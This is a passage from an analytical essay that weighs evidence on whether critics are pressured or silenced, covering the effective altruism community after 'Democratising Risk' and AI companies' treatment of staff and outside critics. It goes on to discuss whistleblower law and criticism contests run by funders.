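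"Democratising Risk" called on researchers to separate the science of extinction from the ethics, state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different values, and put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. It argued that the techno-utopian approach should have competitors, not that it should disappear.

The paper came out as a preprint on SSRN, an online archive for research that often hasn't been peer reviewed, so no journal editor had to approve it. Its "reviewers" were colleagues whom Cremer and Kemp had asked for comments, so anyone who wanted to stop it had to persuade the two of them.

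### What Cremer said happened

Cremer described the reaction in an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021). The published paper was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and she and Kemp had picked about half of the reviewers because they were likely to be skeptical. Many reviewers argued fairly and improved the paper. Others accused her and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions.

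Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the field already welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach either didn't exist or didn't dominate. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They were often senior scholars, who said in private that people who criticized effective altruism's central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other colleagues privately thanked the two for "standing in the firing line" and asked not to be named. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

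She did not say that any funder had intervened or threatened anyone. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she wrote. In a later comment under the post, she said she and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. Her complaint was about people lower down, some of whom influenced junior researchers' funding and jobs. These people could act as though a funder would behave badly even if it behaved well.

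Senior scholars may therefore have been afraid of funders, and junior scholars afraid of senior ones. Both chilling effects could occur without a funder doing anything. No AI company appears in the story either. We would expect groupthink, or dependence on a few donors, to produce pressure on a doubter whose doubts threaten no company, so this pressure is little evidence of capture by industry.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Cremer protected the scholars' identities and didn't say what trying to prevent publication involved. It could have been a threat or a worried friend's advice. *The good delusion* (Kinstler, 2022), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the milder version, that people advised Cremer and Kemp not to publish. It doesn't cite any of those people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

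Émile Torres, by then a fierce public critic of longtermism, later disclosed having co-written an earlier version of the paper. A forum commenter suggested that this might explain the hostility. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft before she joined them in December 2020. She said that she and Kemp parted with Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and that none of the conversations she had described were about Torres. Even if dislike of Torres explained the anger, it would not explain the warnings about money.

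### How funders and critics replied

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied while on holiday, having only skimmed the paper. He said he was sorry that people had discouraged the paper's authors, and he offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned them hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said the fund was interested in paying for critiques.

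Funders would probably have said this in public whatever their practice was. Aaron Gertler offered a better argument. He had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, and was about to join Open Philanthropy. FHI had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that one paper would end those grants. Kemp's center at Cambridge didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it seemed to have no funding from there to lose. Gertler had spent a lot of time looking for a clear case of a funder punishing a critic and hadn't found one.

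He also examined the evidence that Torres had gathered over several months, and found only one actual incident in the section on people being "canceled". In 2013 a moderator had deleted a Facebook post, a decision the moderator now thought was wrong. Kinstler describes what seems to be the same incident. Simon Jenkins, who founded an effective altruism group in Birmingham, had asked in a post whether lifting people out of poverty might increase animal suffering, because they would eat more meat. Someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism phoned to tell him that the post was gone. According to Gertler, the caller was a friend who wanted to discuss the post's ideas. Readers of both Torres and Kinstler could easily have counted this as two incidents.

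Other commenters thought the paper was weak. One, posting as Rubi, wrote that it covered too much and left out the case for differential technological development. Cremer answered that she and Kemp were listing open questions, and that nobody expects the field's standard works to rebut every objection. Another commenter pointed out that ignoring very small probabilities would also rule out voting or canvassing, since one person's chance of changing an American presidential election is below one in 10 million in most states.

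Rubi also argued that funders should eventually stop paying people who keep producing bad criticism. Hardly anyone would object in principle, but as another commenter replied, it is hard to judge the quality of research separately from whether you agree with it, and a funder may be judging criticism of its own ideas. Having several independent funders would help, because if all of them turned a critic down, the critic's case would more likely be weak.

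### Did orthodox papers face less scrutiny?

Cremer thought readers had demanded far more proof from her and Kemp than from authors with conventional views. She wrote that reviewers had contested the case for democracy despite "reams" of supporting evidence, while the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

Brian Martin's double-standard test requires a comparison with similar work, but Cremer compared how colleagues treated a draft with how a field took up an idea. A proper test would need reviewers' comments on a conventional draft that was as broad and as critical of named people, and nobody has published any.

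At least some of the scrutiny was justified. Cremer and Kemp wrote that democracies make war less likely. A commenter who knew the research pointed out that the theory they relied on concerns wars between two democracies, and that most studies find little or no link between democracy and going to war in general. Cremer and Kemp also gave the use of weather as a weapon as an example of a technology that governments had successfully restrained, and credited a 1976 treaty. The same commenter checked the source they cited and found that it also described serious technical obstacles. Reviewers would have been right to object to these passages in draft. They applied a double standard only if they accepted equally loose claims in conventional papers.

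Cremer also reported that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That may be a sign of bias, but honest disagreement would produce the same pattern, because people who identify with a movement mostly believe its ideas.

Martin's weaker indicators are mixed. The people applying pressure were often more senior than Cremer, and they acted as soon as they had seen a draft. But she describes them as coming to the authors and mentions no complaints to an employer. Many people were also willing to argue about the substance, and by her count effective altruists left 253 comments.

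An experiment could settle more than further testimony would. Someone could write a short paper arguing for a ban on some technology and a matching one arguing for differential technological development, with equally weak evidence in both. Forty researchers in the field would each get one paper at random, under an unknown author's name, and say how many changes it needed and whether the author should publish it. With 20 people in each group, the experiment would detect only a large double standard, but Cremer alleged a large one.

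### The authors' careers and Cremer's reforms

Neither author seems to have lost a job in the year after the paper came out. Kinstler still described Kemp as a Cambridge researcher in November 2022. By then Cremer was working on a doctorate at Oxford, funded by FHI, the institute whose founder she had criticized. Her case suggests that critics did not automatically lose their funding.

However, Cremer may be a poor test of what happens to critics. FHI may have promised her the money before the paper appeared. She had also stopped calling herself an effective altruist by the second half of 2020, and told Kinstler that the paper was her "parting gift" to the movement. She therefore had much less to lose than a young researcher who hopes to build a career on the movement's grants.

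MacAskill's reply led to a meeting in February 2022, where Cremer argued for changes in how the movement made decisions. *EA Structural Reforms*, Cremer's undated list for funders, separates the ideas she was fairly sure of from those that needed more study. In the first group, whistleblowers would get legal and financial support, grantmakers would report conflicts of interest in detail, and every organization would list its funders on its website. Each institution would halve its reliance on the movement's money within five years. Collective decisions about grants would replace committees, starting with small sums in a safe area, while random samples of effective altruists checked the decisions of one existing committee. The second group included a separate foundation to investigate effective altruism itself, with a guaranteed minimum budget.

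In January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed, Cremer told the story to a wider audience in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She wrote that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting the movement to adopt her suggestions, and that it had held an essay contest for critics but changed nothing that mattered. Kinstler had earlier reported Cremer's impression that MacAskill thought the existing ways of raising and distributing money were rigorous enough. MacAskill disputed this and said he favored more diverse donors.

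A funder can turn down a reform without suppressing criticism, and might reasonably think that specialists choose better grants than random samples of members would. But MacAskill had invited criticism and received specific proposals, and by Cremer's account nothing changed. In Helen Longino's terms, the movement had a forum for criticism without much uptake. It also still depends on a few donors. If the five years began in 2022, they end in 2027, and FAR.AI got nearly all of a recent funding round from Coefficient Giving.

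Cremer argued in Vox that her reforms would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Sam Bankman-Fried. When Griffes (2023) shared the essay on the EA Forum, Jan Kulveit objected that professional investors with billions at stake, such as Sequoia Capital, had missed the problems too. Griffes answered that effective altruists had known FTX's staff for years, far longer than any investor's background check lasts. Griffes's point is stronger on whistleblowing, because whistleblower protection doesn't require anyone to be a better analyst than Sequoia. But it would have helped only if an insider had known enough to report, and neither Griffes nor Kulveit showed that one had.

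### Other people who said they kept quiet

After the paper came out, Cremer received a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her or admitted to staying silent. One had been "too cowardly" to post for fear of getting "canceled". Someone else wrote to her that after they tried to point out problems, "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". That accusation is more serious than anything Cremer said about her own paper, because it describes an actual punishment, but it can't be checked, because the published excerpt has no name, funder or date.

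Kinstler interviewed many disillusioned members who didn't want to be identified because they feared losing funding or work. Some said that people affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism had asked them not to publish things that might reflect badly on the movement. A spokesman for the center denied that the community would retaliate and said the center encouraged criticism.

Two of the center's documents give slightly firmer support to these fears. In its 2020 annual report, the center logged 137 "PR cases" and described its progress in monitoring "risky actors", meaning people who might damage the movement's reputation. The other document, which someone leaked to Cremer in 2019, is a draft of a scheme to score the center's conference attendees on traits such as IQ and being "value-aligned", with low scores for those who worked on global poverty or climate change. The scheme's instigator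 told Cremer that the center had dropped the idea. A forum commenter thought it was much like the databases that most charities keep on potential donors and recruits. But anyone who knew the center was considering scoring people for agreement would have had a sensible reason to hide a disagreement.

Also in January 2023, about ten people who described themselves as committed effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a very long critique, on the forum. They wrote that many members agreed with much of it but hadn't said so because of the risk to their careers and funding, and that they were anonymous for the same reason. They told a researcher who disagreed with them that they could hardly produce examples of critiques people had been too afraid to publish, and offered their own post as evidence of the fear. He answered that this was partly self-fulfilling, since they had chosen anonymity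 and then cited it to show that critics need it. He thought they would have faced no censure under their own names, and gave the example of a very young critic of the movement's views on economic growth, whom the movement had richly rewarded. Their anonymity is evidence that they were afraid, but not that they had good reason to be.

Michael Plant criticised GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, under his own name for years. From 2015 he urged it to judge charities by how much happier they make people. He came to feel that its staff thought he was a crank and hoped he would go away. But he went on to found a research institute on the subject, with money from at least one donor inside the movement, and by late 2021 GiveWell was preparing its own reports on the subject. In the discussion under Cremer's post, an Open Philanthropy researcher said he had investigated the idea in 2015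 and found the evidence poor, but had published only notes of conversations. Plant had raised his case for six years without hearing those objections. A critic in that position can't tell disagreement from hostility, and the funder could easily have written a few paragraphs of explanation.

Plant and others published criticism under their own names, which shows that doing so didn't always end a career. But people are more likely to speak openly when they have little to lose. Gertler, who was willing to criticize popular figures, mentioned that he had ample savings and skills he could sell elsewhere.

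### Counting papers that nobody published

A chilling effect starts with fear, so testimony is the right kind of evidence for whether one exists. The messages to Cremer are enough to show that some people kept quiet out of fear, but not how many. The dozen people who wrote to her chose to do so, and they are a small part of a movement with thousands of members.

Published papers can't supply the number either, and they can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers draft 100 critical papers and face pressure from colleagues over 50 of them. If the pressure stops 20% of those 50, the other 40 appear alongside the 50 that met no pressure, and 44% of the published authors can report pressure. If it stops 80%, only 10 of them appear, and the share falls to 17%. Outsiders would hear fewer complaints where suppression worked better. They also wouldn't see the papers that people never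 started.

A confidential survey could estimate how common self-censorship is by asking researchers whether, in the past two years, they had dropped or softened a piece of work because they expected to lose money, a job or friends over it. In a field this small, many would worry that someone could identify them from their answers. The survey could protect them with an old technique in which each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes would then not reveal whether that person had self-censored. If 60% say yes, about 50 points of that come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of researchers have censored themselves. The coin adds noise, so the survey would need several hundred people. Asking the same question in another field with only a few funders would show whether 20% was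 unusual. To find out whether the fear was justified, someone would have to check the funders' own records to see how critics' next applications did.

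## How AI companies have treated staff and outsiders who criticize them

Companies leave better evidence of suppression than research communities do, because they use contracts, termination letters and subpoenas, which somebody can leak. Critics of the labs tend to group together contracts that forbid criticism, dismissals of critics and resignations in protest, but these are evidence of different things. A contract that forbids criticism shows that the company wanted silence. A dismissal may be unrelated to the criticism that came before it. A resignation in protest shows that someone inside disagreed, but a person who quits and says why has not been silenced.

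### Agreements not to criticize

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it for the rest of their lives. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

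Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, had refused to sign when he quit that April. The *New York Times* put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day with an apology, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* points out that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving OpenAI this power, though he may not have read everything he signed. But the documents also show that OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60, and that it was still sending out such papers in late April. When one person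 objected, the company warned that those who didn't sign could miss future share sales. Because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, these sales were the main way to cash them in.

OpenAI backed down on May 23, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A company statement quoted by Quartz made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Senior people are the most likely to have these agreements, since they had the bargaining power to ask for them, and they probably also know the most.

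The defense that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is weaker than it sounds, because the threat of taking them could deter criticism without being carried out. For someone with $1.7 million in shares who saw a 10% chance of losing them, a single critical post would have an expected cost of $170,000.

Former OpenAI employees rarely criticized the company in early 2024, but this was not evidence that most had left content, because the agreements gave contented and angry people the same reason to keep quiet. Within a year of the release from those agreements, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their brief accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025).

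Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, in a milder form. In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign secret ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed much of this. He wrote that Anthropic had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing them since June 1 and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee whom Anthropic had by then released from his agreement, replied that his had been quite explicit that he couldn't.

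Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's did, because anyone who refused them stood to lose severance pay rather than shares already earned. But Anthropic started removing the terms about a week after OpenAI backed down, and acknowledged them publicly only after Habryka's post. It probably wouldn't have done either so soon if Kokotajlo had signed.

### Dismissals and a boardroom dispute

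Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, she and her coauthors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and on what grounds, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Google replied that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager, and that it was accepting her resignation immediately, though Gebru says Google fired her.

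Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper Timnit Gebru had co-written ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that she had submitted it a day before the deadline and that reviewers needed two weeks.

Brian Martin's double-standard test fits this case unusually well because the two-week rule applied to hundreds of other papers. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his submissions for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. According to figures from the company's approval system, published by colleagues who supported Gebru, nearly half of all papers gave reviewers a day's notice or less. If their count is right, Google enforced the rule against a paper critical of its products after ignoring it for many others. The comparison covers only the order to withdraw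 the paper. Google could still say that it would have treated an ultimatum from any manager as a resignation.

In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team with Gebru and had coauthored the paper. Mitchell had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. The paper came out the next month anyway and became one of the best-known critiques of language models.

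Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to AI safety, but there is less evidence. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 from the team working on how to control superintelligence. He said that he had sent the board a memo calling the company's security against foreign spies inadequate, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information and denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. He said the document in question was a set of ideas on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. Personnel records showing how OpenAI treated others who shared similar documents would do much to settle the dispute, but the company hasn't published any.

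Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's board, not an employee, and worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 the center published a paper she cowrote on how companies and governments can make their promises credible. It contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere. The *New York Times* obtained an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He thought any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

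Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but hadn't manipulated anyone. In November, Toner and three other directors fired him. She has said they were already discussing firing him before the argument over the paper. He returned within days, and she left the board as part of the deal.

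Most companies would object if a director praised a competitor in print, but OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity, and its members were supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive. The email is good evidence that Altman treated an overseer's public criticism as a problem to manage. It only weakly supports the claim that he removed her for it, because she had also voted to fire him by the time she left.

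### Subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it or opposed its restructuring. These outside critics had signed no agreements with OpenAI and had no jobs there to lose. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. That June, it and another watchdog had published a long collection of complaints about OpenAI's leadership and safety culture, which Nolan (2025) covered as "The OpenAI Files".

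Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he had to list everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He also said insurers then refused to cover the group. For a small publisher, that could do more damage than the subpoena.

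Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That is a fair question about a group that joins a rival's lawsuit, but OpenAI could have learned the answer from funding records, and Calvin's messages with legislators about SB 53, the California safety law, had little to do with Musk. Johnston said he had no money from Musk to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, had received millions from Musk in its early years, so the request is easier to defend there.

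Calvin refused to hand over the messages and said OpenAI never pursued the matter. If OpenAI had needed the messages for its defense, it would probably have gone back to the judge. It would help to know whether OpenAI also subpoenaed groups that had dealings with Musk but had never criticized the company, because leaving them out would be a double standard.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. He wrote that they didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. OpenAI disbanded his small team in February 2026 but kept him on with the title of chief futurist.

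### Economic research that OpenAI may have held back

In December 2025, *WIRED*, citing mostly unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI that September and later joined METR, a move Joe Bak-Coleman counted as a conflict of interest. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that his team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Kwon told staff afterward that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work on both AI's benefits and its disruptions.

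This looks like the suppression of results in drug trials, but the evidence is much weaker because nobody outside OpenAI has a list of the economic studies it started. A company may also decline to publish a study because the work is poor. Cunningham's message shows that at least one researcher felt pressure. A list of finished but unpublished papers, with their findings, would show whether OpenAI was more likely to leave the unfavorable ones unpublished.

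### Resignations in protest

Jan Leike, who co-led Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a letter that the world was in peril. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't describe a decision that Anthropic had gotten wrong.

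Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 got far more attention than either. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

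In the posts that reporters quoted, Coxon didn't say that either company had tried to silence him. The closest he came was to say that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", in a post reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). If he is right, the labs' public statements understate what their leaders believe. Amodei came close to agreeing in an interview with CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), whose headline quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

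Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ran as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and later gave CBS the bland reply that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Then, on September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thought Amodei gave up nothing by saying this, because he accepted the diagnosis but rejected a halt. Coxon was pleased, and told ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), that Amodei's essay on slowing down was "a substantial step" toward what he wanted.

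Current staff also backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct, that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that the company had no plan clearly on track to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. In Solomon Asch's experiments, having one ally was enough to stop most people from going along with an otherwise unanimous majority, and Coxon may have been that ally for some of his colleagues. It would be worth checking in a year whether Hubinger and Marks still have their jobs and their influence. Their statements are already evidence against the idea that Anthropic forbids its staff to say alarming things, but they are weaker evidence about whether staff could safely say that Anthropic should stop.

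Coxon's critics questioned his motives. Goertzel (2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*) argues that Coxon had feared AI and belonged to the effective altruist network long before he worked at either lab, and that the network helped him stage his exit. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. Coxon had been at Anthropic for a few months at most and left before any of his shares there vested.

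If Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier beliefs, the thread is only weak evidence that something Coxon saw inside the labs frightened him, and his case would be another example of homophily. Coxon was also at Anthropic too briefly to have vested shares that the company could have threatened, so his case is a poor test of its tolerance of criticism.

Counting resignations can't show which lab treats critics worse. Nolan notes that most public departures of this kind have been from OpenAI. That may be because Anthropic listens to its staff more, or because its staff had already accepted the argument for racing when they were hired and hold shares that have risen so much that leaving is expensive.

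### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the *New York Times* on the signers' complaint that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers from voicing concerns. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is some evidence of fear, although people also stay anonymous for other reasons.

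The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while most of what worried the signers was legal. It asked companies for four promises:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
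- They would let current and former employees discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets were safe.
- They would not retaliate against someone who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

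California turned part of the letter into law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. That shift in the burden of proof could decide a case like Aschenbrenner's.

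The protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the government or to certain people inside the company. The table shows how it would probably have applied to earlier cases if it had been in force and the person had worked in California.

| Person | Protected by SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
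| Timnit Gebru | No | The harms in the paper weren't catastrophic risks as the law defines them |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Possibly | He worked on controlling AI and reported internally, but a court would have to decide whether weak security was a specific enough danger |
| Helen Toner | No | Director, not an employee |
| Tom Cunningham | No | Economist, with concerns about jobs |
| Jacob Coxon | No | Pretraining researcher who went to the public |

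Coxon's omission seems the strangest, because people who train the models may be the first to notice that one has become dangerous. Such an employee can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, but only to report what looks like a breach of the law.

### From a company to the groups around it

OpenAI's exit agreements prove that the company suppressed criticism, but they don't show capture. Silencing its own staff protected the company and made overseers' work harder by cutting off a source of information, but it didn't win over anyone who was supposed to check the company.

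The OpenAI agreements are almost no evidence about whether safety nonprofits and funders punish dissent, even though these groups share friends and former colleagues with the labs. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to write the agreements whether or not a grantmaker punished dissent, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Evidence against a grantmaker would have to be a document or a pattern of decisions from the grantmaker itself.

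The closest evidence on record of labs restricting outside critics is in their contracts with evaluators. Anthropic had a right to veto METR's review of its February 2026 risk report, and OpenAI's contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing who had paid for FrontierMath. Both contracts gave a lab some control over what an outside organization could say, but each covered only one project, and neither stopped METR or Epoch from criticizing the company in general. A grant agreement that forbade criticism of a lab would be much stronger evidence. So would a pattern of evaluators losing access after harsh reports while evaluators who wrote gentler reports of the same quality kept it.

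The subpoenas are evidence against the version of the charge in which OpenAI controlled the nonprofits, because it would then have had little reason to demand their private messages.

People who fell out with OpenAI have also found work easily in AI safety. Kokotajlo runs his own forecasting group, Cunningham went to METR, and Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight. This suggests that the field doesn't punish OpenAI's critics. But the field has always had closer ties to Anthropic, so we would learn more from what happens to Coxon and anyone else who leaves Anthropic in protest, particularly if they apply for jobs or grants at organizations that depend on Anthropic's investors.

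## Criticism contests, red-teaming prizes and funded critics

Effective altruists and their funders held four contests in 2022 and 2023 that offered critics money, with prizes of up to $1.5 million. OpenAI, by contrast, once threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticized it. A group suffering from groupthink might also hold such a contest, because its members like to think of themselves as open-minded, so the offer alone is weak evidence that a group is free of it. We learn more from who judged the entries, which ones won and what the sponsors did next.

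### The contests

"Red teaming" means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was first announced in March 2022, three months after William MacAskill offered to fund in-depth criticism. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) said they were organizing it because they thought that good criticism earned too little reward, that charities lack the warning a company gets when it loses money, and that members of a growing movement might start deferring too much to its leaders.

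The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund. Judges were supposed to consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important, along with qualities such as novelty, focus and constructive suggestions. Critics could enter anonymously, at least two judges would read each entry, and no judge had a veto. Seven of the ten judges named at the start worked for or helped govern organizations in or close to the movement. One of the seven was Zachary Robinson, then chief of staff at Open Philanthropy.

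The judges received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. The organizers had offered another $100,000 for work likely to cause a very significant change of course, but nobody won it. The largest prize, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, who rebuilt GiveWell's model of how much good its recommended charities do per dollar. He found that GiveWell had made some minor errors and, more seriously, hadn't calculated how uncertain its results were.

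GiveWell ran a narrower contest that autumn, asking only for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses. It told entrants that good work might change how it allocated millions of dollars. Arjmand (2022), in *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*, reported 49 entries and called the contest GiveWell's most successful attempt so far to get criticism from the public.

The most ambitious contest opened on September 23, 2022. In its announcement, the Future Fund said that its interest in AI rested on a few difficult judgments that too few outsiders had examined, and that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow". It published the estimates of its head, Nick Beckstead, who thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. Anyone whose published analysis moved this figure to 7% or 35%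 could win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

These terms slightly favored skeptics over alarmists. Lowering an estimate from 15% to 7% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against the danger, while raising it to 35% takes a ratio of about 3.1 for the danger. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios are about 5.7 and 17, respectively.

The fund acknowledged that it had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI, and that entrants might not trust it to admit a mistake. So it arranged for a separate company to pick a panel of superforecasters, who could award $200,000 or more to an entry they thought the fund had wrongly passed over for one of its largest prizes. This arrangement was never tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that winners were very unlikely to get any money.

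Open Philanthropy (2022) had welcomed the Future Fund's contest, and in March 2023 it launched its own on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and six winners in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy employees judged the entries. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The Institute was not really an outsider, because Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it a few months earlier.

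| Contest | Source of money | Prizes | Entries | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Criticism and Red Teaming, 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $120,000 in total | 341 | GiveWell accepted a criticism of its deworming analysis |
| Change Our Mind, 2022 | GiveWell | Two first prizes and several others | 49 | GiveWell published replies and a plan for handling uncertainty |
| AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $15,000 to $1.5 million each | Not published | Ended when FTX collapsed |
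| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | $225,000 in total | 135 | Judges' views moved only a little |

No comparable contest for critics of the field seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, although the field's largest funder now has far more money and could therefore misspend more.

### What kind of criticism won

Critics can correct work whose premises they share, argue that a whole priority is wrong, or challenge the people who hold power. GiveWell asked only for corrections. Both AI contests invited criticism of priorities. A funder persuaded that AI was safe or very distant would presumably spend its money on something else. Only the first contest was open to all three kinds of criticism.

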